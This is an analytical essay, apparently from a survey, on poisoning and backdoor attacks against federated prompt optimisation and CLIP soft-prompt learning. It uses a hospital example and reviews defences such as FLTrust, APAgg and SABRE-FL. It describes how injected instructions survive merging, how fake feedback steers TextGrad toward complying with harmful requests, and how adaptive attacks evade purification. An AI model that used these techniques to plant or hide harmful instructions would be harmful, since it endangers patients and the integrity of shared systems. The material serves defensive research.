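A client's update gets a trust score of 1 if it points in the same direction as the server's own update, and 0 if the angle between them is 90 degrees or more. The server rescales every client's update to the length of its own, so that no client gains influence by sending a larger update. It then averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

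Suppose the server's update is (1, 0), and Hospitals A, B and C send (2, 0), (3, 4) and (−10, 0). Their trust scores are 1, 0.6 and 0. Rescaling the first two updates to length 1 gives (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and their average, weighted by trust score, is (0.85, 0.30). A plain average of the three original updates would be about (−1.67, 1.33), which moves the first weight in the wrong direction.

In Cao and colleagues' tests, FLTrust worked with fewer than 100 root examples. On one digit-recognition task, its error rate stayed at 0.04 even when 60% of clients were malicious and had adapted their attack to it. FLTrust does not need an honest majority of clients because it bases trust on the server's data, but the server must be honest and the root dataset must not differ too much from the clients' data. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create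 such a dataset. Creating one would be harder for a consortium's server, since the hospitals are collaborating because they cannot hand over their records.

### Why prompts have no median

Chen and colleagues consider Krum and the trimmed mean infeasible for text. They think outlier detection might work with suitable prompts or text embeddings, but did not test it.

Taking a median of prompts fails at two steps. The server would first have to match up the prompts' sentences. A given model weight has the same role in every client's copy, but the fifth sentence of Hospital A's prompt may concern kidneys while the fifth sentence of Hospital B's concerns children's doses. The server would then have to sort the matched sentences, and no natural ordering puts a kidney check between a weight calculation and a unit conversion. Taking the median of the prompts' embeddings avoids both problems, but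 the server would then have to turn the resulting vector back into words, and there may be no sensible prompt with that embedding.

The nearest substitute is a vote that keeps an instruction only if most clients include it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) does something similar for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It splits the documents into groups, gets a separate answer from each group, and has a model write the final answer from the keywords that occur most often in those answers. This makes it possible to prove a limit on the damage a few corrupted documents can do. The method works for question answering because uncorrupted documents about one question tend to support the same answer, but prompts from honest clients differ in exactly the parts that make collaboration worthwhile. The kidney check, the weight calculation and the unit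 conversion each come from only one hospital, so a majority vote would delete all three.

The hospitals could instead keep their prompts separate, answer every question with each one, and vote on the answers. A malicious Hospital C would then have one vote in three. But for the patient with severe kidney disease, only Hospital A's prompt includes the kidney check, so the answers from the other two prompts could outvote the right one. Every question would also require three model calls.

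The parties can again use robust arithmetic if they exchange scores. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), several evaluators score each answer. The system resists a malicious minority of evaluators by combining their scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, drops the lowest-scoring ones and revises its own answer using the rest. For prompts, either approach would depend on evaluators that can recognise bad advice. FedPOB's clients already exchange numbers, but its server adds up their totals. Addition is a linear rule, so one client that reports false scores can distort the result for everyone.

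### Close in embedding space, opposite in effect

Krum and outlier detection need only distances, so a server could apply them to prompt embeddings. Krum would return one client's prompt and discard what the other clients learned. Outlier detection would drop only the prompts that lie far from the rest. Both assume that prompts with similar embeddings have similar effects.

Negation is a simple counterexample. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared a headline about polar bear DNA and obesity with a close paraphrase and with its own negation. Across nine embedding models, the paraphrase's similarity to the headline ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation's from 0.93 to 0.97, and no model placed the paraphrase closer. In a larger test, the models did better on pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, but still placed the paraphrase closer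 in only 77% of cases. The embedding of an instruction to approve metformin despite severe kidney disease may therefore be very close to that of an instruction not to approve it.

Better embeddings could reduce this error. Cao improved the models' handling of negation by giving more weight to the dimensions that capture it, and *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes embedding models on examples written by a language model. Neither method would help with a dose rule that contains no negation and is wrong only for some patients.

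The distance between prompts' embeddings carries some information about how well a prompt works. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) embedded the prompts from several single-party optimisation runs and measured how far apart two prompts could be before their accuracies became unrelated. On a task of labelling financial terms, accuracy stayed correlated over about four times the distance found on the other two tasks, which involved financial formulas and operating software. A server would therefore have to measure this relationship for its own task. The prompts in these runs were also honest attempts at improvement, whereas an attacker looks for prompts whose accuracy can't be predicted from distance.

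An honest prompt can easily be the outlier. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) makes this point about teams of AI agents, where a specialist may stand out because it saw information the others did not. If Hospital B is the only one that treats children, its prompt may lie furthest from the rest. Hospital C's prompt may lie near the centre, since one of CPInj's objectives is to match the style and structure of the global prompt. Removing the most distant prompt would then remove Hospital B's honest prompt instead of Hospital C's malicious one.

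The most promising form of outlier detection measures a prompt's effect on a model instead of examining its wording. *RAGSentinel* (2026) filters retrieved documents by how each one shifts the internal activity of a separate model, using the geometric median to identify unusual shifts. Evasion is harder because the attacker does not optimise against that separate model. The method still needs an honest majority, and it benefits from comparing documents that all bear on the same query. A server could try the same measurement on client prompts using sample questions, but Hospital A's kidney check ought to produce an unusual shift on the very questions where it is needed.

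### Ordinary merging under attack

Without a robust merging rule, the server is protected only if concatenation or summarisation happens to weaken the attack. Liao and colleagues tested CPInj against FedTextGrad's three merging methods (concatenation, summarisation, and summarisation with uniform information density), using GPT-4o-mini on LiveBench mathematics. The attack remained effective against all three, and the defences the researchers added did not restore the accuracy of a clean run for any of them.

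Each method has a plausible weakness. Concatenation passes on the attacker's text word for word, along with any honest advice that contradicts it, without resolving the conflict. Summarisation can drop or soften a harmful instruction, but Chen and colleagues' request to preserve all the original information makes this less likely. The request also protects the final instruction from any change, which is a risk if a malicious client controls that instruction. A server could reduce this risk by adding the final formatting instruction itself after the merge. The extra sentence in the uniform-density version does not tell the model to treat one client's advice with more suspicion than another's.

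### APAgg, step by step

Anchored Purification Aggregation (APAgg), the defence that Liao and colleagues propose, gives the merging model a reason to reject some of what it reads. It compares everything with the original task prompt, which the server wrote before any client took part. A round works as follows:

1. A detector checks each client's prompt. If it flags one, the server replaces that prompt with the current global prompt. The server may also paraphrase the prompts that pass.
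2. The server merges the resulting texts in the ordinary way, for example by summarisation. This is the fallback merge.
3. It pools the same texts into a compact summary of evidence about what the clients changed.
4. It takes the current global prompt as the first draft of the new one. If there is no current prompt, it starts from the fallback merge.
5. A language model criticises the draft. It looks for useful instructions that are missing, suspicious ones that remain and any drift from the original task.
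6. A model rewrites the draft in response. The server repeats the last two steps a fixed number of times and broadcasts the result.

If the number of repetitions is zero, the server broadcasts the fallback merge. Otherwise the fallback may have very little effect, because the published request to the model has no place for it, even though the pseudocode lists it as an input to the criticism.

APAgg starts each merge from the current global prompt. In the first round, this draft is the clean task prompt, so Hospital C's instruction enters only if the merging model adds it, whereas an ordinary summary would include it by default. Once the instruction is in the global prompt, however, it is part of every later draft until the model identifies and removes it.

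### What APAgg takes for granted

The first assumption is that the original prompt is clean. If an attacker had influenced it, for instance by helping to draft the consortium's task description, APAgg would protect the attacker's wording in every round. The server must also be honest, since it stores the original prompt and carries out every step. A server operator who wanted to alter the global prompt could ignore the purified version.

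The cleaning model must also not follow instructions in the text it cleans. The evidence summary contains text from Hospital C, and the draft may too. If the model follows an instruction in either, it may write the attack into the new global prompt. StruQ and spotlighting could help here, because the client's text serves only as data in this call.

APAgg does not count votes, so in principle it could work even if most clients were malicious. FLTrust has the same advantage, but its reference is more informative because a root dataset contains correct answers, which can be used to check whether an update helps. APAgg's reference is the original prompt, which states the task and the answer format but usually contains little guidance on how to get the answers right. It is therefore much more useful for detecting an instruction to do a different task than for detecting bad advice about the real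 one.

### How much accuracy APAgg recovers

The table gives accuracy in per cent under CPInj, first with no defence and then with APAgg. The figure in brackets is for a run with no attack and no defence.

| Model | AIME | AoPS | LiveBench | FOLIO | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64 → 72 (67) | 21 → 22 (45) | 18 → 38 (33) | 51 → 69 (77) | 51 → 72 (71) |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44 → 73 (82) | 41 → 50 (47) | 55 → 69 (71) | 59 → 68 (77) | 17 → 47 (72) |
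| Qwen3-32B | 75 → 78 (79) | 26 → 48 (44) | 42 → 54 (67) | 65 → 57 (71) | 18 → 76 (81) |

On average, APAgg raised accuracy from 43% to 60%, recovering almost three quarters of the loss. On the 12 combinations tabulated earlier for the filters, APAgg averaged 56.5%, compared with 51% for Attention Tracker, the best filter. If each test had 100 questions, eight of the 15 results improved by too much for the choice of questions to explain. Only Qwen on FOLIO did worse with APAgg than without it, and that difference could be chance.

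This is the best result for any defence that Liao and colleagues tested, but it does not isolate the effect of purification, because APAgg begins with a filter and they do not report a version without it. They also do not report APAgg in a clean run, so we don't know whether it reduces performance when nobody is attacking.

As with the filters, a large recovery does not always make collaborating worthwhile. On PubMedQA, APAgg's 47% with Gemini is still far below the original prompt's 71%, although with GPT-4o the purified prompt beat the original by 11 points.

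### The failure on AoPS

With GPT-4o on AoPS, APAgg raised accuracy under attack only from 21% to 22%, while the attack success rate rose from 23.81% to 42.86%. The rise in attack success probably reflects only a few questions. The rates are consistent with an original prompt that answered 21 questions correctly and a final prompt that got five of those wrong without APAgg and nine wrong with it. The purified prompt must have gained about as many other questions as it lost, because total accuracy hardly changed. More seriously, APAgg recovered only one of the 24 percentage points of accuracy that the attack had removed.

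Liao and colleagues suggest that prompts for proof-style problems are fragile, and that purification may remove useful reasoning instructions. Their test with CatAttack supports this. The attack did no damage on AoPS, where GPT-4o scored 49% with no defence. Accuracy fell to 17% with APAgg, so the defence itself appears to have caused the 32-point loss. The original prompt scored about 21%, so a purifier that removed nearly everything the clients had learned would produce roughly this result.

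This does not happen reliably. Against QueryGCG on the same benchmark, GPT-4o scored 45% both with and without APAgg, and Gemini and Qwen did slightly better on AoPS with APAgg than in their clean runs. Across five benchmarks, APAgg changed GPT-4o's accuracy under CatAttack and QueryGCG by at most 5 points in nine of ten cases, and the tenth was the fall to 17%. An operator can therefore expect a small effect in most cases and an occasional large loss, and would need test questions to tell which had occurred.

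APAgg also left some damage in the test where one of 15 clients was malicious. One possible reason is that a compact summary of 15 prompts has less room for each honest client's advice, but Liao and colleagues do not examine this.

### An attacker who expects purification

CPInj was not designed with APAgg in mind, so Liao and colleagues tried a version with an extra objective that rewards text for remaining effective after purification. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in per cent:

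| Condition | AIME | AoPS | LiveBench | FOLIO | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPInj, no defence | 64 | 21 | 18 | 51 | 51 |
| CPInj, APAgg | 72 | 22 | 38 | 69 | 72 |
| Adapted CPInj, APAgg | 66 | 20 | 35 | 68 | 49 |

On PubMedQA, the adapted attack brought accuracy back to 49%, erasing APAgg's gain. Most of the gain survived on LiveBench and FOLIO. These two results are encouraging, but they do not show that APAgg would withstand a persistent attacker on those benchmarks, because the adaptation was modest. The attacker added one objective to an existing attack, whereas the adaptive attackers who defeated most detectors in earlier research searched at length against each defence.

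The attacker's task depends on the merge method. Against ordinary summarisation, the harmful text only has to look worth keeping. Against APAgg, it has to pass the filter, remain in the evidence summary and look to the critic like a helpful instruction that the draft lacks. It must also fit the original task and still cause wrong answers. Hospital C's advice to approve any drug whose dose is in the normal range meets these last two conditions, so it may pass every check without deliberate disguise.

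### What an anchor may throw away

The same checks can also reject honest advice. APAgg instructs the model to preserve the original objective exactly, keep only what helps with the task and make the prompt concise and minimal. The hospitals' original prompt does not mention kidneys, body weight or units, so a critic with no patient records may judge Hospital C's unit conversion to be an irrelevant local detail, even in a round when Hospital C is honest. Like a filter, the critic may also mistake Hospital A's prioritising of the kidney check for an attack. The advice that is hardest for the critic to verify is advice that only one hospital could have supplied, which is also the most valuable product of the collaboration.

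At its extreme, an anchored merge would return the original prompt every time, which would stop any client from doing harm but also from contributing anything. Yin and colleagues make the same point about a numerical server that always outputs zero.

A more detailed anchor would make the critic less likely to treat expected local advice as drift. Before the first round, the hospitals could agree on a task description that lists the kinds of local advice they expect, such as contraindications, rules for children and laboratory units. An attacker could exploit the list by writing a harmful rule about contraindications, so the hospitals might want a clinician to approve new rules in the riskiest categories.

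The server could also keep a root dataset, as in FLTrust, and test each candidate prompt on questions with known answers. Li and colleagues describe numerical defences that evaluate clients' models this way, and their own method uses generated examples to extend a small clean dataset. Even a 20-question test would probably reveal a fall like Gemini's on PubMedQA, which would reduce the score from about 14 correct answers to three or four. Detecting a fall of a few percentage points would take far more questions, and an attacker could target patients whom the test does not cover.

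The test questions would then act as a second anchor, but they would have gaps too. If none of them involved a child, Hospital B's weight calculation would not improve accuracy on the test, and a server that kept only instructions with a measurable benefit would discard it. Cao and colleagues left the server's own update out of FLTrust's average for a similar reason. The update comes from a small root dataset that may not represent the clients' data, and including it would dilute what honest clients contribute. For prompts, the equivalent precaution is to use the test to reject candidates that clearly reduce accuracy, without requiring every new instruction to raise it.

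## Refinement and checking by honest clients

A harmful instruction that survives the merge next reaches the honest hospitals, which have patient records with known correct answers that the server usually lacks. In every round, the hospitals use these records to edit the global prompt, and an edit may remove the instruction. They could also test each new global prompt before adopting it and reject one that makes the answers on their records worse.

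### How an ordinary edit can remove an attack

Suppose the global prompt now contains Hospital C's rule to approve any drug whose dose is in the normal range. Hospital A draws a batch of three questions, including one about its patient with severe kidney disease. The model follows the rule and wrongly approves metformin. The resulting criticism is that the answer relied on the dose alone, so the rewriting model deletes the rule or adds an exception. Hospital A runs the new prompt on the same three questions and keeps it because accuracy has not dropped, so it has repaired the prompt without suspecting an attack.

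For this to work, the batch must contain a question that the instruction spoils. If the instruction causes errors on a share r of all questions, a batch of b questions contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᵇ

An instruction that spoils 40% of questions has a 78% chance of spoiling at least one in a batch of three, and will almost certainly do so within the four local steps that are standard in the CPInj experiments. If it spoils only 2% of questions, the chance is 6% for one batch and 22% over four.

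FedTextGrad's rule for keeping edits does not make up for this. It compares each rewrite with the prompt the hospital already had, so damage in the incoming prompt never counts as a drop. If the batch contains no affected patient, the prompt may score the same with or without the harmful rule, and both versions pass. This comparison also lets in new damage. An edit that spoiled 20% of answers and changed nothing else would pass whenever a batch of three included none of them, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51%.

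A small batch can lead an honest client to keep the attacker's text. Suppose a rewrite replaces the dose rule with a long list of checks. The model now gets the kidney patient right but gets two simpler cases wrong that it had answered correctly with the dose rule. Accuracy on the batch falls from two out of three to one out of three, so Hospital A rejects the rewrite and goes back to the harmful rule.

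Larger batches would expose more problems. Increasing the batch from three questions to ten raises the chance of seeing a problem that affects 2% of questions from 6% to 18%. The loss of clean accuracy seems moderate. When Chen and colleagues gave three clients different tasks and made the same increase in batch size, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points, depending on the number of local steps.

Even a successful repair at one hospital may not survive merging. Hospital B treats children and may never receive a question that exposes the rule. In that case, it uploads a prompt that still contains the rule, as does Hospital C, so the rule is in two of the three prompts that the merging model receives.

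### Whether edits learn from single cases

The repair also depends on the rewriting model tracing an error to the instruction that caused it. Evidence from single-party optimisation gives some reason to doubt that it will. Melcer and colleagues optimised prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three benchmarks, also with batches of three, and in some runs deliberately labelled wrong answers as correct. They found no significant loss of accuracy on any benchmark. They attribute this to optimisation mostly adding general advice about format and method, and rarely an insight from one particular question. If the hospitals' edits work the same way, the kidney patient's case might only add a reminder to read the notes carefully and leave the dose rule in place. However, nobody had planted a harmful instruction in these prompts, and a critic may find it easier to spot a bad rule than to supply missing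 knowledge.

One of their best prompts shows how an honest process can produce a rule that is wrong for a minority. The task was to solve logic puzzles whose right answer is occasionally "unknown". A critic model wrongly treated one puzzle as having a definite solution, and the rewriting model turned this mistake into an instruction never to accept "unknown" prematurely, because the puzzles always have definite answers. Accuracy rose, since the model had been answering "unknown" too often. Hospital C's dose rule is similar in that it is false in general, but a hospital that sees mostly patients with healthy kidneys may find that it helps.

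Melcer and colleagues also tested validation on the logic puzzles. Generating five rewrites and keeping the best one beat optimisation without validation, but generating one rewrite and keeping it only if it scored better gave no significant improvement. FedTextGrad's check resembles the second method, and it reuses the batch that produced the edit. A hospital that can make more model calls would probably gain more from comparing several rewrites on separate questions.

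### More rounds and more local steps

If honest editing reliably removed harmful instructions, more of it should bring accuracy back. Liao and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of local steps per round, using GPT-4o-mini on PubMedQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Setting | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, no attack | 75 | 77 | 77 |
| Rounds, CPInj | 59 | 21 | 60 |
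| Local steps, no attack | 75 | 75 | 71 |
| Local steps, CPInj | 59 | 35 | 68 |

In both experiments, the attack did the most damage at the middle setting. Liao and colleagues suggest that a few extra rounds of editing and merging give the injected instruction higher priority in the prompt, but that honest editing partly dilutes it over a longer period.

The choice of test questions can't explain dips this large, but variation between runs could. If the test had 100 questions, the difference between three and five rounds is about six standard errors, and the difference between three and five local steps is about three and a half. Each figure appears to come from a single run, and the entries for three rounds and three local steps also share an attack success rate of 31.43%, so they are probably the same run reported twice. Melcer and colleagues saw high variance between repeated runs even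 with one model and one method. Small changes to the attack can also have large effects. Accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the attacker rewrote its prompt three times per local step instead of twice. One particularly damaging run in each experiment would produce the same pattern as a real peak at five.

The results show that extra editing by honest clients does not reliably undo the damage. With ten rounds and the standard four local steps, the two honest clients made 80 attempts between them to improve the prompt, and accuracy still ended 17 points below the clean run. The results don't establish that five rounds are especially dangerous, or that an operator can make the system safe by choosing ten local steps.

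The ten-step result of 68% is statistically indistinguishable from the clean run's 71%, but this is not reassuring. The attack success rates imply that the original prompt also scored between 70% and 72%, so with ten steps the honest clients gained nothing by collaborating. Chen and colleagues likewise found that accuracy fell when clients holding parts of the same dataset took more local steps.

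Nor do the experiments measure repair alone, because extra rounds and local steps also gave the attacker more chances to strengthen its prompt.

### When the feedback is false

Honest editing relies on feedback, so false feedback can make the same procedure harm the hospital. Zhao and colleagues studied this with TextGrad and GPT-4.1, using a single party and no merging. They optimised a system prompt over 50 steps on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, while a separate model scored the answers for helpfulness. They then tested the prompts on 300 other harmful requests and measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of those requests that got a harmful answer. The reported change is the highest ASR at any step minus the initial prompt's ASR of 0.07 or 0.08.

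| What the attacker did | Change in ASR |
|---|---|
| Supplied harmful queries | −0.02 |
| Supplied harmful queries and manipulated the scores | +0.48 |
| Put fake feedback inside the queries | +0.23 |
| Put fake feedback inside the queries, with 90% of the data mostly benign | +0.10 |
| Put fake feedback inside the queries, with the queries' boundaries marked | +0.07 |

Harmful queries alone backfired when answers were scored for helpfulness, because the optimiser responded to the first batch by adding safety instructions. When Zhao and colleagues scored answers for correctness instead, the same queries raised the attack success rate by 0.18.

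The score-manipulation attack replaced the helpfulness score with one that measured harmfulness, but still told the optimiser to improve helpfulness. The optimiser followed the scores rather than the instruction. Trace, another optimiser, was almost as vulnerable, with an increase of 0.45.

Fake feedback requires less access than changing the real scores. The attacker only adds text to its queries that looks like a score. The optimiser reads queries and real scores together, so it can mistake the fake score for a real one. Marking where each query starts and ends removed most of the effect without lowering the helpfulness score, but the highest attack success rate was still 0.15, about twice the initial rate.

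Melcer and colleagues, by contrast, found that wrong answers in the training data rarely did harm. The difference probably depends on whether the errors are consistent. Melcer and colleagues added random numbers to arithmetic results, for example, and no instruction could teach a model to reproduce such errors. Zhao and colleagues' false scores consistently rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and an instruction to comply can be written into a prompt in a single sentence.

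In the hospital example, Hospital C cannot change Hospital A's scores, but false feedback could still reach the models that write criticism and revise the prompt. It might be in a referral letter in a patient's notes, or in the global prompt, which both models read at every step and which Hospital C helped to write. Zhao and colleagues did not test an attack through the prompt itself. Marking the boundaries of the prompt as well as the notes would be an easy precaution.

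### Testing a prompt before adopting it

FedTextGrad's check applies only to a hospital's own edits, not to the prompt that arrives from the server. It never runs on the final global prompt, because no editing follows the last merge. A hospital could close both gaps by testing every incoming prompt on labelled questions that it never uses for editing.

Xie, Zhang and Yin (2025), in *CoSIFL*, use such a test for numerical models. Each client measures the new global model and its own last local model on a private test set, and accepts the global model if

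new accuracy ≥ old accuracy × (1 − tolerance)

If the new model scores below the threshold, the client sends the server an alarm and continues from its own last model. For prompts, an old accuracy of 71% and a relative tolerance of 10% would set the threshold at about 64%. A hospital acting as a client would then reject a prompt that scored 51% and accept one that scored 66%.

Liao and colleagues tested defences only at the server, so the rest of this discussion of text prompts is analysis without experimental evidence.

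If the hospital compares each prompt only with the previous one, an attacker could take away four points per round and stay within a five-point tolerance every time. After five rounds, the loss would be 20 points. If the hospital also compared every prompt with the original task prompt, it would catch this slow decline and learn whether collaborating is still better than keeping the original.

Hospital A protects its own patients by refusing a prompt, but this does not directly help Hospital B. It helps indirectly in the next round, when Hospital A starts its edits from a prompt without the new damage.

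### How many questions the test needs

The size of the test set determines how small a drop the hospital can detect. Let l be the share of questions that the new prompt newly gets wrong, g the share it newly gets right, and d = l − g the drop in accuracy. With both prompts tested on the same n questions, Miller's paired formula gives

standard error = √( (l + g − d²) / n )

Suppose the hospital wants to accept an equally good prompt 95% of the time and reject one with a real drop of size d 80% of the time. The drop then has to be about 2.49 standard errors, which gives

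n = 2.49² × (l + g − d²) / d²

For a 5-point drop in which the new prompt spoils 10% of answers and corrects another 5%, n is 6.2 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 365 questions. For a 20-point drop, with 25% spoiled and 5% corrected, it is 6.2 × 0.26 / 0.04, or about 40. The assumption of 5% corrected answers is plausible, since GPT-4o gained three questions and lost 13 between the original prompt and the attacked one on PubMedQA. The requirement grows if a new prompt changes more answers:

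| Comparison | 5-point drop | 20-point drop |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions, 5% newly right | 365 | 40 |
| Same questions, 15% newly right | 860 | 70 |
| Different questions for each prompt, starting from 71% | 1,070 | 70 |

A hospital with 50 spare questions could therefore detect an attack like CPInj, which lowered GPT-4o's PubMedQA score by 20 points, but would usually miss a 5-point loss. It also needs to tolerate small drops in score. If it refused every prompt that scored at all lower on 40 questions, it would reject an equally good prompt about 40% of the time, assuming that 5% of answers changed from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Hospital A would then miss much of what it could learn from the others.

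Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual formulas understate the uncertainty of small tests, so these sample sizes are minimums. A model's answers also vary when it sees the same question again. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, addresses this problem and notes that a model's scores from two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

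Asking each question several times reduces the variance that comes from differing answers to the same question. In Miller's example, four answers per question halve the variance of the score, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Several questions about one patient add less information than the same number of questions about different patients. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. A hospital should therefore count patients as well as questions.

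### Harm too rare to measure

An attacker can evade the test by harming few questions. If Hospital C's instruction affects only 1% of them, accuracy falls by at most one point. If 5% of answers change from wrong to right and 6% from right to wrong, detecting the one-point drop takes about 6,800 questions by the same formula. Hospital A would need around 300 questions just to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, and a single wrong answer would look like an ordinary mistake.

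If the instruction depends on a trigger that never appears in the test set, such as an unusual phrase in a referral letter, no number of ordinary questions would reveal it. In *BaFFLe*, Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020) similarly note that defenders cannot measure how well a backdoor in a numerical model works, because only the attacker knows which inputs activate it.

An attacker can also hide a harmful rule by pairing it with a helpful one. If Hospital C combines a rule that lowers accuracy by three points with a unit conversion that raises it by three, overall accuracy stays the same and the prompt passes however large the test is.

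Separate test sets for high-risk groups would help detect harm that the hospital can anticipate. A rule that spoils half the answers about patients with severe kidney disease might lower the overall score by only one point, but it would cause around 20 extra errors on a set of 40 questions about such patients. Hospital A could build this test set from its own records, though Hospital B might not have enough such patients.

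### Letting several clients judge

Pooling the hospitals' verdicts would cover more kinds of patient. In BaFFLe, randomly chosen clients test each new global model on their own data and vote on it, and the server discards the model if enough of them object. Each client checks both how many errors the model makes and how they are distributed among the possible answers. The hospitals could treat a sudden increase in wrong "yes" answers as a warning even if total accuracy barely changed.

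Andreina and colleagues tested this on an image classifier that an attacker had trained to label cars against striped backgrounds as birds. None of the voting clients had such images. With 20 earlier models for comparison, the clients still caught every poisoned model in the main tests and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of clean ones. They succeeded because inserting the backdoor had also disturbed the classifier's other answers.

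A prompt may not help the hospitals in the same way. An instruction that applies only to one kind of patient could leave answers about other patients unchanged, although CPInj's attempt to target one age group did affect answers about others. A collaboration of three or even ten rounds also would not provide 20 earlier prompts for comparison. On a handwriting task, Andreina and colleagues' method missed every poisoned model when it had only ten earlier models to compare.

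Voting also works poorly with three hospitals. If one of them may be malicious, the server must require two objections to reject a prompt, or Hospital C could block every round alone. But when a harmful rule affects only kidney patients, Hospital A may be the only one to object, in which case the prompt passes. Each hospital should therefore keep the right to refuse a prompt for its own use, whatever the vote.

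The hospitals could instead test each other's prompts before the merge. *CrowdGuard* (2022) does this for numerical models. Clients examine the internal activity of every other client's model and vote on each one, inside protected hardware that keeps the models confidential. With prompts, Hospital A could run Hospital C's upload on its own kidney patients and find the harmful rule before a summary mixed it with the honest hospitals' advice. Without similar protection, Hospital A would also see the full wording of every other hospital's prompt. It would also have to compare each upload with the original prompt, because Hospital B is honest but its prompt has no kidney check either and may get some of the same patients wrong.

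## The same stages when prompts are vectors

Most published attacks on federated prompt learning concern soft prompts for image-text models, usually CLIP. Each client runs its own copy of CLIP, trains only a few prompt vectors, and uploads them to the server, which typically averages them. Unlike in FedTextGrad, the attacker can access the model's internals, and the server can compare uploads arithmetically.

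Suppose the three hospitals use CLIP to label photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. CLIP converts the photograph x into an embedding. It also converts each possible label c, preceded by the learned vectors P, into an embedding, and then picks the closest label:

prediction = the label c with the highest cos( image(x), text(P, c) )

A model with a backdoor works normally except on inputs that carry a trigger, for which it gives the answer the attacker chose. Hospital C might want any photograph x to be classified as benign when a faint pattern t is added to it. The embedding of x + t must then lie closer to the embedding of "benign" than to that of "malignant". The attacker can achieve this by changing P, which moves the label embeddings, or by designing t, which moves the photograph's embedding. The server receives P but not t.

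### A fixed trigger and an optimised one

*FedPrompt* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test that changed only P. Ten clients trained soft prompts for language models, and one of them added a trigger word to its training texts and gave those texts a false label. After one round of local training, that client's prompt produced the false label on every triggered text. The merged prompt hardly changed. On a sentiment benchmark with BERT, it gave the false label on 13.3% of triggered texts, compared with 12.4% when nobody attacked. The paper's explanation is that averaging with nine honest prompts cancelled the backdoor.

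In *SABRE-FL*, Khan, Chandio and Anwar (2025) assumed a more capable attacker. They adapted *BadCLIP* (2023), an attack on a single party's soft prompt, to a federation in which 25% of the clients are malicious. Each malicious client adds noise too faint to see to some of its images and relabels them as the target class. The client then trains the noise and the soft prompt together so that the noisy images match the target label.

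On FGVC Aircraft, a set of photographs of 100 types of aircraft, the merged prompt assigned 93.9% of triggered images to the target type, a share Khan and colleagues call the backdoor accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 32.8%, against 32.3% without an attack, so a client that tested the prompt on its own images would have noticed nothing. The other four datasets were less vulnerable, with backdoor accuracies from 16.3% to 41.7%. Aircraft may have been more vulnerable partly because its ordinary accuracy was low. If CLIP can barely tell the types apart, a small change is probably enough to make it assign a photograph to a different type.

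### How merging rules and a trained filter compare

Khan and colleagues tested four existing defences and their own filter, SABRE-FL. Norm bounding shrinks unusually large updates. FLAME groups similar clients together, excludes those that do not fit, limits the size of the remaining updates and adds noise. The table gives backdoor accuracy in per cent:

| Defence | Aircraft | Flowers | Textures | Pets | Food |
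|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9 | 41.7 | 34.8 | 16.3 | 20.6 |
| Norm bounding | 86.2 | 22.0 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 17.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 83.1 | 12.3 | 31.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Median | 79.4 | 10.4 | 28.1 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| FLAME | 16.4 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| SABRE-FL | 7.6 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

The median and trimmed mean did well on three datasets but badly on Aircraft and textures. Neither rule does much against a malicious prompt whose values fall within the range of honest prompts' values. FLAME was much more consistent, and SABRE-FL beat it by only a few points on most datasets.

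SABRE-FL examines the clients' images instead of their prompts. Before training begins, the server takes a public image collection, adds triggers to some of the images, and trains a small classifier to tell the embeddings of triggered images from those of clean ones. In each round, every client sends the server embeddings of its own training images. The server calculates

score of a client = flagged embeddings / all embeddings it sent

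and leaves out the m clients with the highest scores, where m is the assumed number of attackers. The classifier carried over well to new subjects. When Khan and colleagues trained it only on flowers, it still cut backdoor accuracy on Aircraft from 91.5% to 0.2%.

The filter was less reliable when clients held different kinds of images. With classes spread fairly evenly, it reduced backdoor accuracy on Aircraft from 86.7% to 0.1%. In the most uneven setting, backdoor accuracy was 89.6% with the filter and 81.3% without it. The results in between were erratic (33.0%, then 4.4%, then 83.9% as the data became more uneven), which suggests that a single run is weak evidence about any one setting. Hospitals with different patients would be closer to the uneven end.

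A larger federation also weakened the defence. With 32 clients, SABRE-FL left backdoor accuracy at 24.7% on Aircraft and 14.1% on textures. The figures for textures and pets are identical to those from a separate test in which Khan and colleagues deliberately left two attackers in, so the filter may have missed two attackers here.

### What the filter asks of the server and the clients

SABRE-FL requires participants to trust the server to keep data confidential more than ordinary federated prompt learning does. The three hospitals would have to send it embeddings of patients' photographs as well as soft prompts. Khan and colleagues argue that these embeddings reveal little because CLIP was not trained to preserve the details of individual images, and they describe the remaining risk as a trade-off between privacy and protection.

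Besides trying to reconstruct photographs, a curious server could check whether a hospital holds a patient's photograph that the server already has. Anyone can download CLIP, and it gives the same embedding each time it processes the same image, so the server could compute the photograph's embedding and look for a match among the hospital's uploads. It could do this while following the protocol exactly, whereas PromptMIA's server has to tamper with the soft prompts to learn whether a client holds an image.

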